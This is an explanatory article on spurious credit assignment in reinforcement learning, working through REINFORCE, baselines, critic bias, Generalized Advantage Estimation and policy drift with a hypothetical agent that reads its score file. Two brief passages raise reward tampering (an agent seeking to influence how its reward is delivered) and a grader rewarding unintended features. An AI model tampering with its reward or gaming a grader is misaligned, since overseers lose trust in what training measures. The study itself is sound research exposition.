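# Spurious credit assignment in policy-gradient and temporal-difference reinforcement learning

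## How reinforcement learning assigns credit, and when credit is spurious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward rather than from examples of the right action. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it will collect more reward in future. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses ranging from video games to steering stratospheric balloons. Developers now also train large language models this way.

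A reward often comes after many actions and carries no information about which of them caused it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem, where credit is the share of a reward that an algorithm attributes to one action. The common algorithms assign credit by correlation, reinforcing the actions the agent took before a high reward. They can also reinforce actions that had no causal influence on the reward, and the credit given to those actions is spurious.

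### The basic quantities

The state is the situation the agent faces, which for a chess program is the position on the board. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving a rook. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In some position, for example, the program might move the rook a quarter of the time and push a pawn otherwise.

The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end. If a win earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, every position in a won game has a return of 1. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a win three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73.

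Returns vary from game to game, so the theory works with expected returns:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. If the program wins 60% of its games from this position, V is 0.60.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If the program wins 75% of the games in which it moves the rook here, Q for the rook move is 0.75.
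- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. For the rook move it is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

If the pawn push wins 55% of the time, then V = ¼ × 0.75 + ¾ × 0.55 = 0.60, and the pawn push has an advantage of 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. It is the worse choice even though it wins more than half the time. The advantages in any state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, add up to zero. If every action in a state has the same Q, every advantage there is zero.

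The agent starts with none of these figures. Each finished game gives one return, 1 or 0, and the algorithm has to estimate the figures from many such games.

### Coming before a reward and causing it

Marvin Minsky set out the credit assignment problem in 1961. A learning machine makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game of chess, but the game gives it only a single result, so it needs a way to divide the credit among those decisions. Minsky considered dividing it equally, with each of a million decisions getting a millionth, and thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another.

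Giving every action in an episode equal credit fails in an example from Pignatelli and colleagues. An agent picks one of two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. The later actions are closer in time to the reward and occur in every successful episode, but they don't affect the outcome. Exact advantages would give them no credit, because after the first step both actions have the same Q-value and so an advantage of zero. Spurious credit therefore arises when an algorithm estimates the advantage from a record of actions and returns, not from the definition of the advantage.

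*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats credit as a causal contrast. Measuring an action's influence directly would require restoring the world to the state just before the action twice, once to let the agent take the action and once to substitute a reference action. The same rules would govern everything downstream in both runs, and the difference in return would be averaged over many repetitions. If the average difference between taking an action and omitting it is zero, the action is reward-irrelevant.

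Without such a restoration, a record of what happened may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's demonstration, a hidden fair coin determines which of two actions is taken, and every episode ends with reward 1. This record is consistent with a world where action 1 always works and action 0 would have failed whenever the coin picked action 1, so action 1 is better by ½ on average. Exactly the same record would result if the roles were reversed and action 1 were worse by ½.

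A learning agent can usually distinguish cause from correlation better than someone reading its logs. It samples its actions from its policy, and given what the agent has observed, the sampling does not depend on any hidden variable. This works like random assignment in a medical trial, so with enough episodes, the correlation between action and return within a given state converges on the causal effect. But training has a limited number of episodes, and many algorithms replace returns with estimates. Both can make the correlation differ from the causal effect.

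### An illustration: the score file

A simple hypothetical agent starts each episode by either reading a file that holds its scores, with probability p, or leaving the file alone. It then attempts a task and succeeds with probability q, whether or not it has read the file. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. There is no discounting and no penalty for the extra step, so reading the file has no effect on reward.

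Here V = q before the choice, and Q = q both for reading and for not reading, so both advantages are zero. If p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, a thousand episodes will contain, on average, 100 in which the agent reads and succeeds, 100 in which it reads and fails, 400 in which it succeeds without reading, and 400 in which it fails without reading. Half of the reads come before a reward, but none of them causes one.

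An agent that succeeds in 100 of 200 episodes when it reads its score file, and in 400 of 800 when it doesn't, has the same success rate either way. Psychologists call the difference between two such rates ΔP, and here it is zero. People are poor at this comparison. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* reports experiments in which ΔP was always zero, yet participants consistently judged that the two events were positively linked. Someone who repeatedly watches an agent open its score file and then succeed could make the same error. A more worrying interpretation is that the agent is looking for a way to influence the process that delivers its reward (reward tampering).

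### Pigeons on a timer

The best-known case of animals appearing to credit an action for a reward it did not cause is in B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. A clock presented food to hungry, caged pigeons for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed a response so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting it. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

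Skinner explained the behaviour as a feedback loop. The bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it tends to do that again. If the next food comes soon enough, the bird is likely to be doing the same thing, which strengthens the behaviour further. One bird that had acquired a side-to-side hop hopped more than 10,000 times after Skinner stopped the food before the behaviour died away. The hop returned when the feedings resumed. When Skinner extinguished it a second time and restarted the timed feedings, the bird took up a walking pattern instead, as one would expect if the choice of behaviour depended on chance.

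Later experimenters doubted Skinner's explanation. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) found that three of their four birds on timed feeding at first mostly held their heads in the food opening, the act that most often coincided with food, and then abruptly switched to pecking. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, saw no such pecking, but their birds behaved so similarly that the researchers credited the species' ordinary food-seeking routines rather than individual accidents. Skinner maintained his explanation in *Upon Further Reflection*, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) largely sided with the doubters in their review, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*.

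So the pigeons are weak evidence that accidental reinforcement shapes animals. The case for it in reinforcement learning rests instead on the update rule. Programmers write that rule, so anyone can work out from it how it will treat an action that merely happened to precede a reward.

### Four reasons why training may strengthen a useless-looking behaviour

Suppose the agent with the score file had a reading rate of 0.2 at the start of training and 0.6 at the end. This rise could have happened in four different ways, only some of which involve spurious credit.

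One source of spurious credit is sampling noise. If a batch has ten episodes with reading and ten without, at q = 0.5, the two counts of successes will differ by three or more in about 26% of batches by chance. The algorithm then makes reading more or less likely, depending on which group happened to succeed more often. At any fixed policy, these changes average to zero. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a forum essay, describes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as associating a reward with every action that came before it. It argues that the wrong adjustments should eventually cancel, provided the agent meets the same situation again and again. Even so, the policy can drift considerably in a single training run, which may end before the errors cancel.

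A model by Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, shows how such luck can look like a habit to an observer. Each of four identical activities has a fluctuating strength, the strongest activity occurs, and a reward increases every strength in proportion to its current value. When Staddon and Zhang rewarded every step, regardless of the activity, one activity usually dominated for stretches of about 100 to 1,000 steps, but none dominated over a long enough run. The stretches became much shorter when they cut the probability of reward to one half. They therefore doubted that this process explained the published pigeon results, because food was always intermittent in those experiments.

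A biased estimator's errors do not average out over more episodes. Many algorithms use a critic, a learned estimate of expected return. Suppose the critic predicts a 0.6 chance of success after reading and 0.5 otherwise, when the true chance is 0.5 in both cases, and the algorithm uses these predictions in place of the final reward. If the agent reads with probability p = 0.2, the estimated state value is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. Reading then appears to have an advantage of 0.08, when its true advantage is zero. Scoring more episodes with the same critic repeats the error, so correcting it requires a better critic or less reliance on the critic. Zhang therefore treats critics, and models that judge intermediate steps, only as proxies for causal credit until they have been calibrated against actual continuations or interventions.

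Generalisation can produce the same habit even when credit was assigned correctly where the agent learned it. The policy is usually a neural network with one set of parameters for all states, so an update in one state also changes behaviour in others. The agent may have trained earlier on tasks where the score file also listed the tests it had failed. Reading the file helped there, so the algorithm correctly strengthened the habit, which then carried over to tasks where the file is no use. Skinner noticed something similar in people. A bowler may twist an arm after releasing the ball, a movement that would have changed the ball's direction while the hand still held it. Skinner distinguished this from card players' rituals, which have no such origin. Timberlake and Lucas's account of the pigeons also fits generalisation better than noise. When they put the food hopper in the floor of a large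 chamber, the birds circled it much as they would when foraging on the ground. The comparison is loose, since evolution selected much of the birds' behaviour.

Finally, the behaviour may really increase the reward. If the file in the example instead contained a hint that raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, reading it would have a true advantage of 0.08, the same figure that the faulty critic produced, and the algorithm would be right to strengthen it. Or the grader may give extra marks to answers that mention the previous score, which its designers never intended. Reading then increases the reward without helping with the task. The credit is not spurious in either case, even if the behaviour looks odd to someone who thinks the reward measures something else. An experimenter can test for this by preventing the agent from reading on these same tasks and leaving everything else alone.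 The average reward on these tasks falls if reading really increased it, and stays the same if the habit came from noise, a biased critic or other tasks.

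## How REINFORCE strengthens every action in a rewarded episode

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs an episode, computes the return, and makes every action the agent took more likely in proportion to that return. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the algorithm and proved that this indiscriminate update moves the policy, on average, in a direction that raises expected return. Later algorithms keep the same core, and *BASIS* (2026) treats PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, which developers use to train language models, as different ways of reducing the noise in REINFORCE.

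### Deriving the update

Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters (in a neural network, its weights), π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and R for an episode's return. The expected return J is the sum, over every episode that could occur, of the episode's probability P times its return R. Training should change θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, derives it in four steps:

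1. Changing θ changes how probable each episode is, but not the return of an episode in which the same things happen. So ∇J is the sum of ∇P × R.
2. Nobody can list every possible episode, but the agent can sample some. The sum becomes an average over samples if each term contains the factor P, and calculus supplies that factor, because ∇P = P × ∇log P. So ∇J is the average of R × ∇log P over the episodes the agent produces.
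3. P is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action and of each response from the environment. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the other terms drop out, and ∇log P is the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the actions the agent took.
4. One sampled episode therefore gives an unbiased estimate of ∇J, meaning that the estimates average out to the true gradient. The algorithm takes a step of size α along it:

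θ ← θ + α × R × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + …]

Each term in the brackets is the direction to move θ to make one of the agent's actions more likely. Every term is multiplied by the same return. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success strengthens every action in the episode and a failure changes nothing. The third step makes the method practical because the agent needs no model of its environment, but it also leaves the update with no information about which action produced the return.

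In Williams's suggested implementation, each parameter has a single accumulator that adds up the bracketed terms during the episode, and the reward multiplies the whole sum at the end. Williams described such algorithms as measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward, and found the version for multi-step episodes especially slow because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same complaint about language models in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model may take several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer to a maths problem, and that training then reinforces those wrong turns along with everything else.

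### Rewards that came before the action

The formula credits an action with the whole return, even rewards that arrived before the agent took the action. Removing those earlier rewards doesn't change the expected gradient. In any state, the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their gradients add up to zero. Since π × ∇log π = ∇π, the average of ∇log π over actions sampled from the policy is also zero.

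An earlier reward is already fixed when the agent chooses an action. Once we know the current state, learning that reward does not change the probabilities of the next action, so its average contribution is the reward times zero. A later reward, however, may depend on the action. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* illustrates this with someone who decides each morning, with equal probability, whether to jog or go to work early. Knowing what happened the day before does not change the 50% chance of a jog, but knowing that the person went to work early reduces it to zero.

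The algorithm can weight each action by the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards. If an agent earns its only reward, of 1, at step 3 and reads its score file at step 5, reading the file gets a credit of 1 under the original formula and 0 under this one. Using the reward-to-go removes one source of noise without changing the average update. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as when a grader marks finished work, because every action precedes the reward and gets full credit for it.

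### The score file, update by update

Take again the agent that may read its score file before attempting a task, where reading has no effect on its chance of success q. Let the policy have one parameter for this choice, the logit θ, which gives a reading probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A logit of 0 means p = 0.5, and higher logits mean more reading. For this policy ∇log π equals 1 − p if the agent reads and −p if it does not, which gives the following updates with a step size of 1:

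| Episode | Probability | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and succeeds | p × q | +(1 − p) |
| Does not read and succeeds | (1 − p) × q | −p |
| Fails, with or without reading | 1 − q | 0 |

Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the agent reads before its first success. The logit rises by 0.5, and p rises to about 0.62. A second success after reading adds another 0.38 to the logit and raises p to about 0.71, even though reading contributed to neither success. If the agent had first succeeded without reading, p would have fallen to 0.38.

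The average change in the logit is nevertheless zero:

q × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0

At p = 0.71, reading accompanies 71% of the successes, and each of these adds 0.29 to the logit. Each of the other 29% subtracts 0.71. The more frequent behaviour does collect more accidental rewards, as in Skinner's feedback loop, but the difference in step size offsets this exactly.

The individual changes are not zero, though. Their variance is

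q × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = q × p(1 − p)

The variance of the updates grows with q, so it is highest for an agent that always succeeds, even though a constant reward carries no information about its actions. Subtracting a baseline from the return would remove this effect.

The updates for a useful action are noisy, but their average is positive. If reading raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the logit at p = 0.5 would rise by an average of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 per episode. The standard deviation of a single update would be about 0.37, nearly fifteen times as large. Averaging over about 220 episodes would reduce the standard deviation to the size of the average update. Researchers call this batch size the gradient noise scale. It is infinite for an irrelevant action because the average update is zero.

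### Why an early accident can last

The average change is zero across many runs, but developers usually keep only one. Among runs that start at p = 0.5 and reach two successes, about 62% have both successes after the same choice. Half of those runs end with a reading probability of 0.71 and half with 0.29, even if only their random seeds differ.

An episode may also contain many irrelevant choices, say a hundred, each with its own logit and a starting probability of 0.5. After five successes, about 13 of them will have accompanied every success and reached a probability of 0.83, and another 13 will have fallen to 0.17. The agent will then have habits, although no particular habit was likely in advance.

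A step size of 1 exaggerates the pace of the drift. With α = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the logit's standard deviation after a thousand single-episode updates is at most about 1.1. A drift of that size either way corresponds to a reading rate of roughly 0.25 or 0.75, which is still enough to look like a preference.

The policy changes slowly when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.99, a success after reading raises the logit by only 0.01. A success without reading would weaken the habit, cutting p to about 0.97, but the agent now rarely skips reading, so at q = 0.5 this happens only once in 200 episodes on average.

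Given unlimited training, the habit would eventually reverse. The logit moves in bounded steps that average zero, so it must either settle at a finite value or swing without limit in both directions, and it cannot settle because successes keep moving it. But the average wait for p to return from 0.71 to 0.5 is infinite, as is the average wait for a gambler to win back a loss by betting on fair coin tosses. Most runs return much sooner than the few very long ones that make the average infinite.

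Other update rules make an accidental preference permanent. Williams discusses linear reward-inaction, an older rule that applies the same kind of step to p itself rather than to the logit. Under this rule, the agent always settles on a single choice, sometimes the worse one. For an irrelevant action, the average of p across runs never changes, so an agent that starts out reading 20% of the time has a 20% chance of ending up reading every time.

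### Exact and sampled gradients

In the score-file example, the expected return is q whatever the value of p, so the exact gradient with respect to p is zero, and an agent that follows it from p = 0.2 stays there. Under REINFORCE, p changes only because the gradient is estimated from a few episodes.

For this reason, an agent can learn the wrong action even when its choice affects the reward. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave an agent two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They trained it with natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the agent does something improbable, and added 1 to both rewards so that the update strengthened whichever option the agent tried. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% got stuck on the worse option at three increasing step sizes. The exact gradient would have led every run to the better option.

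In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) found a general trade-off behind such results. Natural policy gradient and another accelerated method reach the best action much faster than the plain method with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients both have a positive probability of permanently committing to a poor action. The plain method avoids this because its steps shrink as p approaches 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain method, with any constant step size, eventually settles on the best of several actions with probability 1.

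The proof of that result assumes that no two actions have the same expected reward. Reading and not reading the score file have the same expected reward, so the theorem does not apply and does not rule out lasting accidents under REINFORCE. An algorithm that is certain to find the best action where one exists can still wander between equally good actions.

### Actions that share parameters

So far, each irrelevant choice has had its own parameter. In most policies, choices share parameters, so an update to one action usually changes the probabilities of others.

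This happens even without a neural network. Suppose an agent has three options with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, each with its own parameter, and earns a reward of 1 after taking the second. With a step size of 1, the update in *Small steps no more* raises the second option's parameter by 0.95, lowers the first's by 0.90 and lowers the third's by only 0.05. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the third option's probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.09, even though the agent never took it.

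A single weight in a neural network affects many outputs, and Williams showed that its update adds up the contributions from all of them. This can systematically strengthen an irrelevant action. Suppose the agent can read its score file, which doesn't help with the task, and a file of tests, which raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. The logit for reading the score file is w + u and the logit for reading the tests is w + v, where the shared parameter w represents a general tendency to open files. The agent starts with a 0.5 probability of reading each file.

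Reading the tests raises w by an average of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 per episode, and the score file's own contribution averages zero. The agent therefore becomes more likely to read its score file. This isn't due to chance. The exact gradient has the same effect, because raising w increases the expected return by way of the tests. Nothing lowers the probability of reading the score file again, since reading it carries no penalty and the average change in u is zero. An unbiased gradient guarantees that the parameters move, on average, towards a higher return, but not that the probability of an irrelevant action stays the same.

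### Superstition in Roller Champions

Game developers have encountered this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play a sports game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena, carry a ball past a series of checkpoints and shoot at a goal. To encourage teamwork, the developers gave every team member the same reward whenever one of them made progress, and penalised them all whenever the opponents did. An agent skating on the far side of the arena could therefore earn a reward for a goal it had done nothing to help score. The developers thought this made their agents susceptible to "superstition", and enlarged the training batches to prevent it.

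As a second remedy, the developers blocked the agents from selecting moves that were temporarily unavailable, for instance while a player recovers from using them. Choosing such a move has no effect. They called this step imperative for overcoming superstition. Before they introduced it, training was unstable, and when they used penalties, the agents ended up doing nothing. Blocking a useless move prevents it from receiving any credit, whereas a larger batch only averages out the accidental credit.

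The team reported no comparison of batch sizes and no count of superstitious actions. It also trained with PPO, which adds a critic and other safeguards to the REINFORCE update. Its account is good evidence that experienced developers worried about rewards for other players' actions, but it does not establish how much the larger batches helped.

### Does more data cure the problem?

Collecting more episodes reduces the accidental credit that comes from noise. Averaging each update over B independent episodes divides its variance by B. In the example with α = 0.1, a thousand updates that each average 100 episodes would leave the logit with a standard deviation of at most 0.11, or reading rates of about 0.47 to 0.53. This takes 100,000 episodes instead of 1,000. The reduction is smaller if the episodes resemble one another, because dividing by B assumes independent samples, as *When Do Larger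 Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out.

Larger batches delay drift but do not stop it. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, proved this for a related family of search algorithms, which keep a probability for each bit of a solution and shift it towards the values found in the best samples. If a bit has no effect on quality, its probability changes by zero on average but still drifts to 0 or 1. For one of these algorithms, the number of rounds this takes is proportional to the number of samples selected per round and inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

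Engineers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which can cancel the larger batch's protection against drift. If they double both, each update has twice the variance but the same number of episodes yields half as many updates, so the total drift per episode is unchanged. Language-model training usually uses optimisers that rescale each gradient by its typical size, and a common rule there is to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of training, and in its model the rule also leaves the random movement per response the same at every batch size. Under this rule, a larger batch makes faster use of the hardware but doesn't protect against drift.

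Their experiments also indicate how noisy such training is. The batches they used to train a mathematical language model were 60 to 2,000 times smaller than the gradient noise scale. But with several updates per round of sampling, a batch eight times larger needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many responses to reach 15% accuracy, depending on the learning rate.

More data does not help against bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error of an averaged gradient as

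bias² + V/B

where V is the variance from a single episode. A larger batch shrinks only the second term. They also estimate how closely the averaged update points along the true gradient, using the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. It is roughly c/√(1 + ν/B), where ν is the noise scale and c is the value that an unlimited batch would reach. For an unbiased method c is 1, and the batches of Li and colleagues would then give cosines of only about 0.02 to 0.13, so there is plenty of room for improvement. For a biased method c is lower whenever the bias changes the gradient's direction, and no batch size can raise the cosine above it.

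In the score-file example, reading the file doesn't help, but the faulty critic overrates the chance of success after reading by 0.1. If the algorithm uses the critic's predictions in place of the reward, with a step size of 1, the logit rises by an average of p(1 − p) × 0.1 per update. An unlimited batch removes the noise but not this increase, so a hundred updates would take the reading rate from 0.2 to about 0.7 in every run. With true rewards and an unlimited batch, the rate would stay at 0.2.

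Wei and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, comparing PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. PPO generally did better with small batches, where its critic reduced the noise. When PPO relied heavily on its critic, GRPO overtook it at a batch size of about a thousand in mathematics, and at 256 in a pendulum-balancing task with 25 actions per episode. When PPO relied on the critic less, the two tied in mathematics. In a harder simulated running task with 200 actions per episode, PPO with lighter reliance on its critic still led at the largest batch tested, 65,536 episodes. Noise can therefore remain the larger problem even at batch sizes that few developers could afford, especially in long episodes, since their upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions.

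Extra episodes also add little information when the agent behaves in much the same way in all of them. If the agent now reads its score file every time, another million episodes will contain no case in which it succeeds without reading the file.

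## What baselines and advantage estimates remove

REINFORCE gives every action in a successful episode full credit, even when the agent nearly always succeeds and one more success carries little information. A baseline reduces this effect. It is a reference value b that the algorithm subtracts from the return, so that the step for each action becomes

α × (R − b) × ∇log π(a|s)

With a baseline of 0.9, a success counts as 0.1 and a failure as −0.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that subtracting the baseline compares the outcome with what the agent could expect from that state. In practice the baseline is usually a critic's estimate of the state value V(s).

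### Why the average update does not change

Subtracting b adds −b × ∇log π(a|s) to each step. As with an earlier reward, b is the same whichever action the agent samples, so its average contribution is zero:

Σ π(a|s) × b × ∇log π(a|s) = b × Σ ∇π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0

If b did depend on the sampled action, it could not be taken outside the sum.

The baseline can still differ between states. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) allows it to depend on every state and action before the current one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that it can even be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled action. This lets developers of language models compare each response with other responses to the same prompt.

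The proof also assumes that the agent samples actions from the policy being updated. Systems that train language models often sample responses from a slightly different policy, such as an older copy. They correct for this by multiplying each update by a ratio, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Han and Hu point out that if the system caps these ratios to limit noise, the baseline term no longer averages to zero.

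Suppose the older policy reads the score file with probability 0.2 and the current one with probability 0.4. The ratios are 2 for reading and 0.75 for not reading, and the weighted average of ∇log π is 0.2 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0. If the system limits the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the average becomes 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.112. Without a baseline, training would lower the logit for reading by 0.112 × q per episode on average, although reading has no effect on reward. As well as removing noise, a baseline of q removes this bias, because R − q averages zero whether or not the agent reads.

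### How much noise a baseline removes

Return to the agent that samples from its current policy, reads its score file with probability p and succeeds with probability q either way. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of q, the updates are as follows:

| Episode | Probability | Change in logit, no baseline | Change in logit, baseline q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and succeeds | p × q | +(1 − p) | +(1 − p) × (1 − q) |
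| Reads and fails | p × (1 − q) | 0 | −(1 − p) × q |
| Does not read and succeeds | (1 − p) × q | −p | −p × (1 − q) |
| Does not read and fails | (1 − p) × (1 − q) | 0 | +p × q |

The average change is zero in both columns. Since reading doesn't affect the return, the variance for any baseline b is the average of (R − b)² multiplied by p(1 − p), which works out as

[q(1 − q) + (q − b)²] × p(1 − p)

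Without a baseline, the variance is q × p(1 − p), where q is the agent's success rate. A baseline of q reduces it to q(1 − q) × p(1 − p), which removes a fraction q of the variance. The reduction is 10% when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, 90% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 100% when it always succeeds, which eliminates the drift.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) derives the same kind of product for policies in general by assuming, for simplicity, that ∇log π is unrelated to the return. That assumption is exactly true for an action that has its own parameter and doesn't affect the reward.

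Here q is the best constant baseline, because (q − b)² is smallest when b = q. When actions do affect the return, the minimum-variance baseline is the average return weighted by the squared norm of ∇log π. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) adapts this baseline to language models by weighting each response in proportion to its length.

The reduction is large enough to matter. At q = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, a thousand single-episode updates without a baseline would leave the logit with a standard deviation of up to 1.5, and one standard deviation either way would give reading rates of about 0.18 and 0.82. With the baseline, the standard deviation is at most 0.47, which gives rates of about 0.38 and 0.62. A baseline also makes useful actions easier to detect. If reading raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and p = 0.5, a baseline of 0.55 reduces the batch size at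 which the noise equals the average update from about 220 episodes to about 98.

### Sparse rewards

When success is rare, the expected return is close to zero, so the baseline subtracts little. At q = 0.01 it removes 1% of the variance. The agent succeeds about once in a hundred episodes, and every action in the successful episode gets a credit of 0.99 instead of 1. Baselines therefore help least on hard tasks early in training, when a lucky episode can have the most influence on later behaviour.

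When success is common, most of the drift comes from accidental blame instead, because failures account for most of the remaining variance (90% at q = 0.9). An agent that happened to read its score file before a rare failure becomes less likely to read it again.

When rewards are 0 or 1, a positive baseline also makes the actions in a failed episode less likely, whereas without a baseline that episode would not affect the update. *Zero Collapse* (2026) tested this on problems where the reward drops abruptly to zero beyond a threshold. The baseline made sudden losses of reward much less common at a learning rate of 0.00001, but it did not prevent failed runs at 0.0001, so a small enough learning rate is still necessary.

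A baseline can slow learning down. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, trained agents that initially chose the best of ten options only 2% or 3% of the time. The agents learned more slowly with the average of past rewards as the baseline than with no baseline. They mostly chose an inferior option, so the baseline settled near that option's reward, and the best option's probability increased only slightly the few times they tried it.

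### Exact advantages and estimated ones

The true advantage of reading the score file is zero, so an algorithm that weighted each action by its exact advantage would never change how often the agent reads it, even if reading it were already a habit.

Algorithms don't have exact advantages, so they usually estimate them as the observed return minus V(s) (*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). For reading, this estimate is 1 − q after a success and −q after a failure. It averages zero, but it isn't zero in any single episode unless success is certain or impossible. The return also reflects luck and the agent's other actions, and subtracting V(s) removes only the part of the return that was predictable before the action.

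Schulman and colleagues note that exact advantages would give almost the lowest possible variance.

### Generalized Advantage Estimation

Their method for estimating advantages, Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), relies partly on the observed return and partly on a critic. It starts from the temporal-difference (TD) error, the amount by which the critic's forecast changes over one step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

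Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and V is the critic's estimate. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of the current TD error and all later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage estimate includes only the first TD error, so it relies on the critic's forecast one step later. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(sₜ).

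In the score-file example, with no discounting, a perfect critic predicts q before the agent chooses and q again afterwards, whether or not it read the file. The first TD error is therefore zero. The second arrives with the result of the task and equals R − q. The estimated advantage of reading is

λ(R − q)

This is zero at λ = 0 and has the full noise of the usual estimate at λ = 1. Its variance is proportional to λ², so setting λ = 0.95 removes only about 10% of it. A longer delay between the reading and the result removes more. If the delay is 20 steps and nothing in between changes the forecast, the weight on R − q is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which removes 87% of the variance.

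With a perfect critic, a low λ preserves all the real credit. If the file contains the useful hint described earlier, the critic's forecast rises from 0.52 to 0.60 as soon as the agent reads it. The first TD error is therefore 0.08, which is the true advantage. The later TD errors average zero, so they add only noise.

Real critics are imperfect, and Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ well above zero. They trained simulated robots to balance a pole, walk and stand up. Setting λ = 0 gave excessive bias and poor performance, while the best values were about 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing and 0.96 to 0.99 for walking on two legs. At these high values, an irrelevant action just before a surprising result still receives most of the accidental credit.

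### What critic error puts back

Take again the faulty critic that overrates the chance of success after reading by 0.1. On average, GAE then rates reading above not reading by 0.1 × (1 − λ). For an agent that reads half the time, with a step size of 1, the effect on the logit is:

| λ | Average change per episode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.025 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.0125 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | +0.00125 | 0.24 |
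| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0, every episode raises the logit by the same 0.025, regardless of whether the agent read the file or succeeded. At λ = 0.95, the average change is 20 times smaller, and noise hides it at first. But the accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. If the critic never improves and the steps are small, the bias exceeds the noise after about 36,000 episodes.

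Some critic errors don't change the average update. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 both before and after a choice between two options, when the true chance is 0.5. The error is the same for both options, so it doesn't favour either. The poorer baseline only makes the updates noisier. Spurious credit arises when the critic's error depends on the agent's action.

The order of updates also affects the advantage estimates. A critic fitted to the latest episodes before the policy update already reflects their outcomes. If it fits them perfectly, every TD error is zero and the policy learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues therefore updated the policy first, using the old critic.

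### Baselines with the same variance can lead to different policies

A baseline affects how soon the policy settles on one option, as well as the amount of noise. When Chung and colleagues added 1 to both rewards in their two-option experiment, they were in effect using a baseline of −1. This made the agent more likely to repeat its past choices regardless of their quality, which they call committal behaviour. With a high baseline, by contrast, most trials weaken the chosen option, so the policy stays varied for longer.

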